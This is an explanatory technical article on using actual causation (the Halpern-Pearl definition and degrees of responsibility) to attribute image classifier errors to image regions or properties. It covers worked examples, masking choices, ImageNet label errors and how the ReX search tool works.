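# Using causal explanations of image classifiers to attribute errors to specific features

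## What it means for a feature to cause a classification error

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "husky", "mug" or "tumour". Developers train it on many images that people have labelled, adjusting its parameters until its labels mostly match the human labels. Given a new image, the classifier computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. That score, usually between 0 and 1, is the classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the label is wrong.

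A classifier makes an error when it gives an image the wrong label. A classifier that checks scans for tumours can err by reporting a tumour where there is none (a false positive) or by missing one (a false negative). Classifiers with many labels can also mistake one kind of thing for another. ImageNet, a photograph collection widely used in research, has a thousand labels, many of them for similar things, such as breeds of dog.

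When a classifier's error has consequences, someone may need to know what in the image caused it. An attribution is a claim that a feature caused, or helped cause, an output. The feature may be a region (a set of pixels in one image) or a property (something a person can name in the picture, such as snow, a scar or a hospital's marker). Judging such a claim requires a definition of "cause" that applies to a single event.

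### Causes of a single event

Saying that a feature caused a classifier to mislabel one photograph is a claim about a single event, like "The faulty brakes caused this crash", rather than a general claim like "Smoking causes lung cancer". Philosophers call the causal relation in single-event claims actual causation.

The simplest test is the but-for test, familiar from law, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test can fail when something else would have caused B in A's absence. In a standard example used in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test even though people would call it the cause.

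The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used causal models to build a definition that handles such cases. A causal model M consists of variables, some of which get their values from outside the model, while each of the rest has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A setting u of the outside variables is called the context. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the bottle story, the variables record who throws, whose rock hits and whether the bottle breaks. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits.

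Let X be one or more variables, x their actual values, and φ the event to explain. In the modified definition of 2015, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the event both really occurred.
- AC2: there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty) with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one changes X and holds W at the values it really had, the event does not occur.
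- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the formula after it is true in that model and context, and the square brackets contain an intervention. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. For Suzy's throw, W can be the variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle, which was in fact 0. If that variable stays at 0 and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of W works for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

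Earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also let the analyst set W to values it never had, and critics found counterexamples. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

Sometimes a cause has several members. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Neither passes AC2 alone, but the pair does, so each is part of a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) follows the convention that a part of a cause counts as a cause.

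Such parts seem to matter less than a cause that works alone. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A feature that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If someone wins an election 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because switching that one vote would reverse the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other supporters must switch before one more switch would reverse the result, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

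That formula uses the 2001 definition of cause. For the modified definition, *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) gives 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the number held fixed. Neither formula has any moral content. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, blame, which depends on what an agent believed at the time. If ten marksmen fire and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, while all ten have blame of 1/10.

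### A worked example: the husky in the snow

Researchers apply this to a classifier by treating the classifier as a causal model with two layers. The first layer has a variable for each pixel or region, which is 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is masked (replaced by a value such as a flat colour). The second layer is the output. Masking one region does not change the others, so W, the set of variables held at their actual values, can stay empty. An actual cause is then a minimal set of regions whose masking changes the output, and a region's responsibility is 1/|X|, where X is the smallest such cause that contains it. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) accept but-for reasoning under these assumptions, but warn that real images may contain causal connections between pixels that no current method takes into account.

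In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a husky with four regions: snow (S), ears (E), muzzle (M) and collar (C). It returns "wolf" if the snow is visible along with the ears, the muzzle or both, and "husky" otherwise, so wolf = S ∧ (E ∨ M). When the whole photograph is visible, the classifier wrongly returns "wolf".

We can find which regions are enough to produce "wolf" by masking the whole image and then uncovering regions. Snow alone gives "husky", as do the ears and muzzle without snow. Snow with either the ears or the muzzle gives "wolf", so the minimal sufficient sets are {S, E} and {S, M}. Adding the collar to either set also gives "wolf", but the larger set is not minimal.

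We can instead start from the full photograph and mask regions. Masking the snow alone changes the label, so {S} is a minimal necessary set. Masking only the ears or only the muzzle leaves the label unchanged, because the other is still visible. Masking both changes the label to "husky", so {E, M} is the other minimal necessary set, and the collar is in neither set.

The snow makes a difference without any other change, so k = 0 and its responsibility is 1. The ears make a difference only once the muzzle is masked, so k = 1 and their responsibility is 1/2. By symmetry, the muzzle's responsibility is also 1/2. No combination of changes makes the collar matter to this classifier, so its responsibility is 0.

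Many popular tools instead use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. To compute it, one uncovers the regions one at a time, in every possible order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is uncovered. The collar can be ignored here, which leaves six orders of snow, ears and muzzle. In the four orders that do not begin with snow, uncovering the snow changes the label to "wolf". In the two that do, uncovering the second region changes it, and that region is the ears in one order and the muzzle in the other.

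| Region | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary set | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (S) | {S, E} and {S, M} | {S} | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ears (E) | {S, E} | {E, M} | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Muzzle (M) | {S, M} | {E, M} | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Collar (C) | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values and the responsibilities put the regions in the same order, but they measure different things. The Shapley values add up to 1 because they divide one change of output among the regions. The responsibilities add up to 2 here, but they need not reach any particular total, because each depends on the easiest circumstances in which that region would matter. The reader needs the sets to see that masking the ears and muzzle together flips the label, since neither column shows this.

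Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, raise this objection against importance rankings in general and measure how much it matters. On 100 photographs of cats, they masked the segments ranked highest by SHAP, a tool that approximates Shapley values, using as many segments as their own method had needed to change the label. The label changed in 61.9 percent of cases, so in more than a third of cases the highest-ranked segments were not enough to change it. Their own method scored 100 percent by design, since it searches until the label changes.

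Unlike real classifiers, the husky classifier is also monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the photograph can only push it towards "wolf". Kelly and Chockler show a network that labels both a whole image and a subset of its pixels "ladybug", but changes the subset's label to "eft", a young newt, when a handful more pixels from the image are added. They prove that for monotonic classifiers every sufficient set overlaps every necessary set, as in the table, but this is not guaranteed for other classifiers.

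The two versions of responsibility can also give different scores, so a score needs to be reported with its definition. Halpern discusses a lamp that lights when at least two of three switches match, with one switch at 1 and the other two at −1. Under the 2001 definition, the switch at 1 is a cause, and the 2004 formula gives it responsibility 1/2 because the lamp would depend on it if one of the others moved to match it. Under the modified definition, it is not part of any cause, so its responsibility is 0.

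### Explaining an output and finding a fault

The husky calculation did not use the fact that "wolf" was wrong, so the sets and numbers would have been the same if the animal had been a wolf. The formal model that Kelly and Chockler use for real networks does not include the correct label either. Its output variable is 1 when the masked image gets the same label as the full image, and 0 otherwise.

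In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used a search program called ReX to find approximately minimal sufficient pixel sets for 15 ImageNet classifiers, following the same procedure for right and wrong labels. On 500 images with known labels, the sets were larger on average for wrong labels than for correct ones in all 15 classifiers. For one ConvNext model, the sets covered an average of 12.2 percent of the image for wrong labels and 7.5 percent for correct ones. The gap was smaller for one vision transformer, at 11.1 percent against 9.8. Set size alone cannot identify an error, however, since the sets for Inception V3, an older network, averaged 23.1 percent of the image even when its label was correct. For another 500 images, the correct labels were not available, so the researchers could not separate right answers from wrong ones and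 reported only one overall average.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) compares actual causation with consistency-based diagnosis, an engineering method for finding what is wrong with a system, which Ray Reiter proposed in 1987. One assumes that every component works, writes down how each should then behave, and adds the observed behaviour. If this produces a contradiction, one looks for the assumptions that must be dropped to remove it. In Bertossi's example, an And-gate takes inputs a and b, and an Or-gate combines its output with input c. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the circuit should return 1, but it returns 0. Dropping the assumption that the Or-gate works removes the contradiction, while dropping the one about the And-gate does not, so the diagnosis is a faulty Or-gate.

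Causal explanation starts with a system that works as built and identifies which parts of the input determined the output. To turn a classifier's output into a diagnosis problem, Bertossi has to stipulate an expected output that differs from the real one. His second circuit is a small classifier with inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and output 0. He requires the output to be 1 and, having no reason to suspect the gates, treats the input values as the possible faults. Flipping either the second or the fourth input alone gives the required output, so each is a diagnosis. The search is the same as for actual causes, but it is a diagnosis only because of the stipulated output, which the classifier cannot supply.

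One can also locate a fault without being able to explain the output. In an earlier article, *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, Bertossi (2023) tries to derive the first circuit's wrong output from the assumption that the Or-gate is broken. The derivation fails because the model describes only how working gates behave, so he has to add a rule about what a broken Or-gate does.

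The husky's misclassification can be explained even though no part of the classifier is broken, since it applies its rule exactly. "Wolf" is an error because someone who knows the dog says so, and that kind of judgment can be wrong. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 150 of 10,000 images, no annotator selected the official ImageNet label as something the image contained. If a network's prediction differs from the label on one of those images, an attribution of the supposed error might explain a correct prediction.

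Knowing the correct label is not enough to decide which features to blame for an error. Masking the snow turns "wolf" into "husky", but so does masking the ears and muzzle, and nobody would blame the error on those. Choosing the snow requires a view about which features should affect the label. Halpern describes a way to build such a view into the definition, which he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Their method ranks situations by how normal they are, and disregards a cause if the situation that demonstrates it is less normal than the real one or cannot be compared with it. A husky without snow around it is normal and a husky without ears or muzzle is not, so the method keeps {S} as a cause and disregards {E, M}. A person has to supply both the ranking and the correct label.

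### Region, property or training data

"The snow caused the error" can mean three things, and each calls for a different experiment.

| What the claim blames | In the husky case | What one would change to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A region of this image | The pixels of region S | Mask those pixels and run the classifier again |
| A property of the scene | Snow on the ground | Edit the photograph, or take another of the same dog, without snow |
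| A defect in the training data | Wolves mostly in snow, huskies mostly on grass | Retrain on a more balanced collection and run the same photograph |

Showing that a region caused an error does not show which property of the region caused it. Region S contains snow, but it is also bright, bluish and smooth, and masking it removes all of these properties at once. Vermeire and Martens found that a classifier labeled photographs of a beacon "missile" because of a patch of background. They suggest that the clouds there resembled an exhaust plume. This interpretation is plausible, but removing the patch does not test it.

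The two-layer model cannot show that the training images caused an error, because it has no variable for them. Halpern stresses that the choice of variables affects what counts as a cause. In the forest-fire example, adding variables for the mechanism (match only, lightning only, or both together) turns lightning from part of a cause into a cause in its own right.

Not every error comes from a misleading background. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) attributes 112 of 200 misclassified images to a similar appearance between two classes, and only 18 to learned correlations, such as "shower curtain" for a bathroom that has none. In 6, the reference label was wrong. Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, found a comparable division in six networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Confusions between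 similar shapes did not depend on the network, while interference from non-essential parts of the image varied from one network to another. Their distinction is qualitative, and they leave measuring it to later work. It can still help narrow the search for a cause, since an error that several different networks share is less likely to come from one network's reliance on background.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) traces ResNet-50's errors from individual images towards the training data. The method edits a misclassified photograph until the network returns the true label, and a person then looks at what changed. These edits suggested that the network mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. To see whether the pattern held beyond single images, the researchers collected 50 photographs from the internet for each type of error.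 The network misclassified 74 percent of the spoons and 48 percent of the sandals. The researchers then retrained its last layer on half of the photographs. The 74 percent error rate shows that the error recurs among painted spoons, but attributing it to the paint also requires the error rate for plain wooden spoons.

### The correction test

Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives image x, y the correct label, and x′ the image with the suspected feature changed. A method that explains the output looks for a change that makes f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the correction test requires f(x′) = y. If the original label is wrong, these conditions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with more than two, the change may produce a different wrong label.

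Adding a third label to the husky example shows the difference. The rule for "wolf" stays the same, but when it fails, the classifier now returns "malamute" if the collar is visible and "husky" if it is not. The full photograph still gets "wolf", for the same reasons and with the same responsibilities as before. Masking the snow now produces "malamute", which is also wrong. Getting "husky" requires masking either the snow and collar or the ears, muzzle and collar.

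The definition of actual cause can accommodate this, because φ may be any event, including "the label is not husky". The minimal causes of that event are {S, C} and {E, M, C}:

| Region | Responsibility for "wolf" | Responsibility for "not husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (S) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ears (E) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Muzzle (M) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Collar (C) | 0 | 1/2 |

The collar is irrelevant to the classifier's "wolf" output, but it belongs to every set of features that would have restored the correct label. Someone who asked only why the classifier returned "wolf" would therefore not have found the collar.

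Masking often changes a classifier's label to a similar class, so it can easily replace one wrong label with another. When Kelly and Chockler masked the pixels that a network needed for "ladybug", the label changed to "leaf beetle", and the label for an image of a colobus monkey changed to "guenon", another monkey. Both original labels were correct, but if the second image had shown a third species of monkey, the same change would have replaced one error with another. In another case, a network wrongly labelled an image "ox", and masking changed the label to "moped". The change alone doesn't show whether the new label was an improvement.

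Vermeire and Martens built two versions of their search around this difference. SEDC removes the segments whose removal most reduces the current label's score, until any other label scores highest. SEDC-T takes a target label and removes the segments whose removal most raises the target's score relative to the current label's. On a photograph labelled "military uniform", SEDC blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, which changed the label to "mask". SEDC-T left the neck in place when the target was "suit", and when the target was "bow tie" it removed the ribbons and a button but kept the bow tie. The regions identified as causing the "military uniform" label therefore depended on the alternative label.

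The targeted search was given 2,121 misclassified ImageNet photographs, with the correct label as the target and 15 seconds for each, and reached the correct label in 1,831 cases (86 percent). This is good evidence that removing some set of segments can usually correct the error, but weaker evidence that the set found is the true cause. The search can keep removing segments until the classifier gives the correct label, and the experiment had no independent record of why each error occurred.

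Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse that the network labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". Both objects were present, so the network's label was arguably correct for something else in the photograph. In one of these cases, the network still did not return "mouse" after the researchers removed every segment except those containing the mouse, so removing a distraction could not correct the label.

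## Setting up the question: the error, the candidate features and how to remove them

Before looking for the cause of an error, an analyst needs to confirm that the classifier was wrong, decide what to compare its output with, list the features that could have caused the error, and choose what to replace a feature with when removing it. Each of these choices can change which features the analysis identifies as the cause.

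### Confirming the error

The first thing to check is the reference label, the one that counts as correct. Estimates of how many ImageNet reference labels are wrong have risen as checks have become more thorough. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the 50,000 images of the validation set, which researchers use to test classifiers. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image. For 2,916 images, or 5.8 percent of the whole set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the images the algorithm did not flag.

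Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators label all 50,000 images from scratch. About 12 percent of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8 percent contained nothing from any ImageNet class. Some corrections took research. For example, the team confirmed that one "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The new labels may also need correction. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators reviewed difficult images on which the AI model GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and in about half the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

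Wrong labels are more common among apparent errors than among images in general, because a good classifier's prediction tends to differ from a wrong label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this using the new annotations. Of the images that one ResNet-50 apparently misclassified, 28 percent had a wrong reference label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. The network's prediction differed from the reference label on about 2,500 of every 10,000 images, and about 700 of those had wrong labels. This means its prediction differed from the reference label on about 63 percent of the mislabelled images, but on only 20 percent of the correctly labelled ones.

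The proportion is higher still when many classifiers fail together. Guo found 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had a wrong label, 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11 percent had a correct label and showed a single kind of object. When many classifiers get an image wrong, the investigator should therefore check its label before looking for other causes.

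These rates do not apply to other datasets. In CIFAR-10, where about 50 people voted on each test image, the most common vote differed from the official label for only 0.8 percent of them. Even for ImageNet, the 2026 annotations and an earlier relabelling from 2020 agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of images. Each disputed case therefore needs its own check, preferably by someone who knows the subject.

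Skipping this step undermines the correction test. If the reference label is wrong, a targeted search like Vermeire and Martens's will look for regions whose removal turns a right answer into a wrong one, and it will often find some. If the image shows several labelled objects, the useful question is why the classifier favoured one of them. If it shows none, no output can pass the test.

### Fixing the classifier and the input file

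An attribution applies to one version of one classifier. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate model from each of five families and compared the pixels that were sufficient for the label, using images that all five classified correctly. The average overlap for each pair of models was between 0.14 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). For a photograph of a seashell, most models' sets lay near the top of the shell, but ResNet152's was somewhere else. An investigator who tests a newer release or a similar public model may therefore find the cause of a different classifier's output. To make their runs repeatable, the researchers recorded the date of the model weights, the software versions and the search settings, and used the same random seed throughout.

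The input needs the same care, because most classifiers resize and crop an image before processing it. Guo took correctly labelled images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified in the standard central crop and tried 324 other crops of each. For 90 percent of the images, at least one crop produced the correct label. But the same procedure also produced the reference label for 78 percent of the images where that label was wrong, so the result does not show that the original crop caused the error. With 324 attempts, some crop will often produce a related label, whether or not that label is right.

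The investigator should keep the original file and the exact preprocessing code, and check that together they reproduce the original label and confidence. Otherwise the error may change or disappear before any masking.

### Stating the contrast

"Why did the classifier return 'wolf'?" can mean "Why 'wolf' rather than any other label?" or "Why 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?" For the three-label classifier described earlier, masking the snow is enough to answer the first question, but answering the second also requires masking the collar. The investigator should choose the comparison label before running any tests, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever label makes the suspected feature look responsible.

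Kelly and Chockler introduce contrastive explanations as answers to "why did this happen, and not that?", but the formal definition they cite does not specify the "that". It requires a minimal set of features Y such that some input x matches the original everywhere outside Y and f(x) ≠ c, where c is the original label. Any label other than c satisfies this condition, so to ask why the classifier did not output "husky", one has to replace f(x) ≠ c with f(x) = "husky".

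The question may also concern the classifier's confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Reproducing the original confidence took 82 percent of the image. This matters if a system acts only on outputs above a confidence threshold, because the small set doesn't explain why the system acted.

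### Choosing the candidate features

A method can attribute an error only to features on its list of candidates. Single pixels give the finest list, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, which form far too many combinations to test. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that finding exact minimal sufficient sets is intractable in general. Practical methods therefore group pixels into regions.

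The way pixels are grouped affects the result. LIME, a widely used tool, takes its regions from an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture, and does not revise them. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which these regions had no medical meaning and LIME performed poorly. A fixed grid does not depend on colour but can cut through objects. If the grid divides an image into quarters and the decisive object is in the centre, all four quarters may receive the same score. The search program ReX reduces this problem by starting from several random divisions of the image, 20 by default, and averaging the results.

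Responsibility scores also depend on how finely one divides the image. Suppose we split the husky photograph's snow into a left half and a right half, and the original two-label classifier responds to snow if either half is visible. Masking just one half then leaves the label unchanged, so each half has responsibility 1/2, the same as the ears or the muzzle, whereas the undivided snow had responsibility 1. The classifier and the photograph are the same, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same division.

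Named properties such as "snow" or "a hospital's marker" are easier to discuss than regions, and a property can cover scattered parts of the image. But although regions can cover every pixel, nobody can be sure that a list of properties is complete, because it contains only what someone thought of.

### Whether the features affect one another

Most methods assume, as the husky example did, that the candidate features are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern define this to mean that, in any context, setting some of the variables does not change the others. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) adopts the assumption for image regions because it greatly simplifies the definitions of cause and responsibility.

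Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that covering a cat's ear in a saved image does not alter the pixels of its eye. The assumption can look doubtful because, as *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) points out, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, nearby pixels should show its eye. Chockler and colleagues reply that this is a correlation within the data, which arises because a cat was in front of the camera. Their example is coloured patches laid over ImageNet photographs, which leave all the uncovered pixels unchanged.

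Chockler and Halpern describe a case where one pixel does affect another. Both pixels have power, but when the first is on, it switches the second off. A classifier returns "active" if either is on. Masking the first pixel in a saved image changes the label, because the image records the second as off. Switching off the first pixel in the device would let the second come on, so the label would stay the same. The second pixel is a back-up, like Billy in the story of Suzy and Billy.

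The two positions are compatible because the defence works for edits to a finished file, such as masking, but does not cover claims about what the camera would have recorded if the scene had been different. Chockler and colleagues also make an exception for models such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations* excludes tables and spectral data.

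Named properties are usually not independent. Snow on the ground makes a photograph brighter and may hide the animal's paws. Suppose that a classifier returns "wolf" for any bright photograph of a dog, and that the snow made this one bright. If an editor removes the snow and lets the picture darken, the label changes, so the snow was a cause. The label stays "wolf" if the editor removes the snow but keeps the brightness as it was. Both results are correct, because the snow influenced the label only through brightness. An investigator who edits a named property, for instance with an image generator, therefore has to say which other properties the edit held fixed and which it allowed to change.

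### Choosing the masking value

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region really means replacing it. Replacement values fall into four main kinds, each with its own weakness:

| Masking value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A constant, such as black or grey | It adds a flat shape with sharp edges, and changes almost nothing where the region already had that colour |
| A blur | It keeps the average colour, so blurred snow is still white and smooth |
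| Part of another image | It brings in objects and textures of its own |
| Generated content | It may put the removed feature back, or add something else that affects the label |

All four can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, known as out-of-distribution images. The label may then change because of the replacement rather than the removal of what was there. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution. ReX's default value is 0, applied after preprocessing. Many classifiers' preprocessing subtracts an average colour, so 0 often corresponds to a mid-tone rather than black, and a reader can't tell which from "masked with 0" alone.

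Unfamiliar masks may also explain why Inception networks had such large sufficient sets. Kelly and colleagues suggest that these networks perform less well on masked images.

Cropping raises the same problem. Volkov and colleagues cut out each annotated object and had classifiers label the crops. The accuracy of EVA-02, a large vision model, fell from 91.4 percent on whole images to 58.0 percent on the crops. Many of the crops show small objects, and the researchers think such models probably do badly because they were trained on whole images. The drop therefore doesn't establish that EVA-02 relied heavily on background.

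Jain and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches from photographs and compared a ResNet, which needs a complete grid of pixels, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches and can leave some out. Blacking out patches pushed the ResNet towards labels unrelated to the photograph, even when the patches were unimportant. The researchers called this distortion missingness bias. The transformer was much less affected when its patches were left out. Leaving patches out is useful only when the classifier under investigation is a transformer.

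An earlier approach was to train a network on masked images, so that the masks were not new to it at test time. Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked each image's pixels with an attribution method, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a constant in both the training and test images, and trained a new network on the modified training images. If the new network's accuracy fell sharply, the removed pixels had carried information that the network could not recover from the remaining pixels. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

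Retraining deals with the unfamiliar masks, but it also replaces the classifier. Suppose a network relied on snow when the dog's ears would have served equally well. A network retrained without the snow can learn to use the ears, and its accuracy may hardly fall, even though snow caused the original network's error. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information that a network could use, not what caused one network to mislabel one photograph. Researchers use other tests, including scores based on inserting and deleting pixels, to measure how well attribution methods find a known cause.

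Chockler and colleagues tested whether attribution tools include irrelevant patches in their explanations. They added patches to ImageNet photographs before running the tools, then measured how much of each explanation lay outside the patches. For a ResNet-50, this share was 97 percent for ReX and between 85 and 92 percent for the other tools. However, the researchers used only patch positions that left the label unchanged, so the experiment did not test how the tools behave when a patch changes the label.

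### Testing with several masking values

The investigator can quickly check the masking value by masking the whole image. If the classifier returns "wolf" for a completely black image, then no pixels from the photograph are needed to produce "wolf" under black fill, and the sufficient set, as Chockler and colleagues formally define it, is empty. The investigator then needs a different masking value to learn anything about sufficiency.

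A more general safeguard is to require the same result under different replacements. Kelly and Chockler let the masking value vary between pixels, so another image can serve as the mask. They then define a type of sufficient explanation that must hold under every mask in a chosen set. They find no natural equivalent for necessary sets, so the investigator has to compare those results mask by mask.

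A classifier labeled a photo of a husky in snow in front of a fence "wolf". The table below gives invented results for the same photo after the investigator replaced either the snow or the fence.

| Replacement | Snow replaced | Fence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black | husky | husky |
| Blur | wolf | wolf |
| Grass from another photograph | husky | wolf |
| Generated background without the feature | husky | wolf |

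If the investigator used only black fill, both regions would pass the correction test, and the fence would seem as responsible for the error as the snow. But the fence fails the test with generated fill. The most likely explanation is that the black patch itself changed the label, which the investigator can check by placing a black patch of the same size over another part of the background. The snow passes with three of the four replacements and fails only with blur. A plausible explanation is that blurred snow still looks much like snow. The investigator can test this by changing the region's colour, but not by blurring it more heavily, because the region would stay white.

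The investigator should choose several masking values before seeing any results, repeat each test with all of them, and report the label and confidence for each. Reporting only the majority result is worse because similar masks can share a fault. Black, grey and white patches all add sharp edges, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between a patch and a realistic background. In the example, the report should say that replacing the fence corrected the label only when the fill was black.

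## Finding the pixels responsible for a wrong label

After confirming the error and choosing the masking values, an investigator can look for the pixels that produced the wrong label. Trying every combination of regions takes only 16 images for the four regions of the husky photograph, but it is impractical for 50,176 separate pixels because the number of combinations has more than 15,000 digits.

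ReX, the main tool built on the Halpern-Pearl theory of actual causation, tries a small selection of combinations instead. It sends altered copies of an image to the classifier and uses only the outputs, so it works even when a company keeps its network's internals secret, as long as the investigator can submit images.

### From DeepCover to ReX

ReX's *Background information* traces the tool back to DeepCover, which ReX's developers published in 2020. DeepCover used statistical fault localisation, a debugging technique that ranks the lines of a program by how strongly running them is associated with failed tests. It masked pixels at random and ranked them with the same kind of statistics. It then uncovered pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returned.

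In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, an earlier version of *Explanations for Occluded Images*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) kept DeepCover's final step but ranked pixels by causal responsibility. They designed the method for photographs in which something blocks part of the object, so that the pixels responsible for the label are in separate places. On photographs without such obstructions, it located the known object in 72.3 percent of images, compared with 76.7 percent for DeepCover.

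ReX keeps this design but searches in more detail. The 2021 program stopped splitting a region once its height or width fell below a tenth of the image's, whereas ReX continues until a region has fewer than 10 pixels. ReX also splits combinations of regions that produce the label together, while the 2021 program split each region separately.

### How the search works

Chockler and colleagues describe the procedure in full. With the default settings, it runs as follows:

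1. ReX splits the image at random into four rectangular regions.
2. It makes a copy of the image for every combination of visible regions and masks the rest. Four regions give 15 combinations with something visible. One of these is the original image, so the classifier has 14 new images to label. A copy passes if it gets the same label as the original.
3. ReX gives each region a responsibility score. It looks for passing copies in which the region is visible and masking it as well would change the label. If k is the smallest number of masked regions in any such copy, the score is 1/(k+1). If there is no such copy, the score is 0.
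4. It takes the smallest passing combination and splits its regions into four again, repeating steps 2 and 3. If the label needs two regions together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it splits the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops splitting when a region has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four regions have the same score.
6. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting splits. Each time, it divides a region's score evenly among the region's pixels, and it combines the results into one score per pixel.
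7. It masks the whole image and uncovers pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the original label returns. The uncovered pixels are the result.

The published pseudocode for step 3 omits the requirement that masking the region change the label, although the accompanying text includes it. An implementation without this requirement would give every region a score of 1, because the original image passes with nothing masked.

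The repeated starts matter because a single split gives a crude ranking. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one start, the map of scores marks the right areas only roughly. After ten, it has two peaks, one on each side of the person. After a hundred, the peak around the rear tyre dominates, though the other is still visible.

The final set of pixels can be tiny. In an example from the ReX documentation, the set for a photograph of a ladybird covers 0.04 percent of the image, or about 20 pixels at a size of 224 by 224. Averages are larger and depend on the network. On ImageNet photographs, Chockler and colleagues report 3.3 percent of the image for a ResNet-50 and 16.9 percent for a vision transformer. A person might not recognise anything in 20 scattered pixels, but those pixels were enough to produce the label under the chosen mask.

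### Why ReX approximates

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every classifier. Checking that the set is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but checking that it is minimal is hard because any smaller part of it might also be sufficient, and a set of m pixels has 2^m subsets. Computing exact sufficient responsibility, the paper's formal version of the score, is also intractable.

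*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) gives a linear-time algorithm for computing exact responsibility when the classifier is a logical formula that uses each variable only once, such as the husky rule, S ∧ (E ∨ M). A neural network does not come with such a formula, and for other formulae the paper has to use a brute-force method that takes exponential time.

ReX needs at most on the order of 2^s · n · N runs of the classifier, where s is the number of regions in each split, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting splits. With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, this is about 16 million runs. The bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the number of runs for an exhaustive search doubles with every added pixel. In practice, ReX takes much less time than the bound suggests because it discards most regions early. Chockler and colleagues report about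 six seconds per image on a graphics processor.

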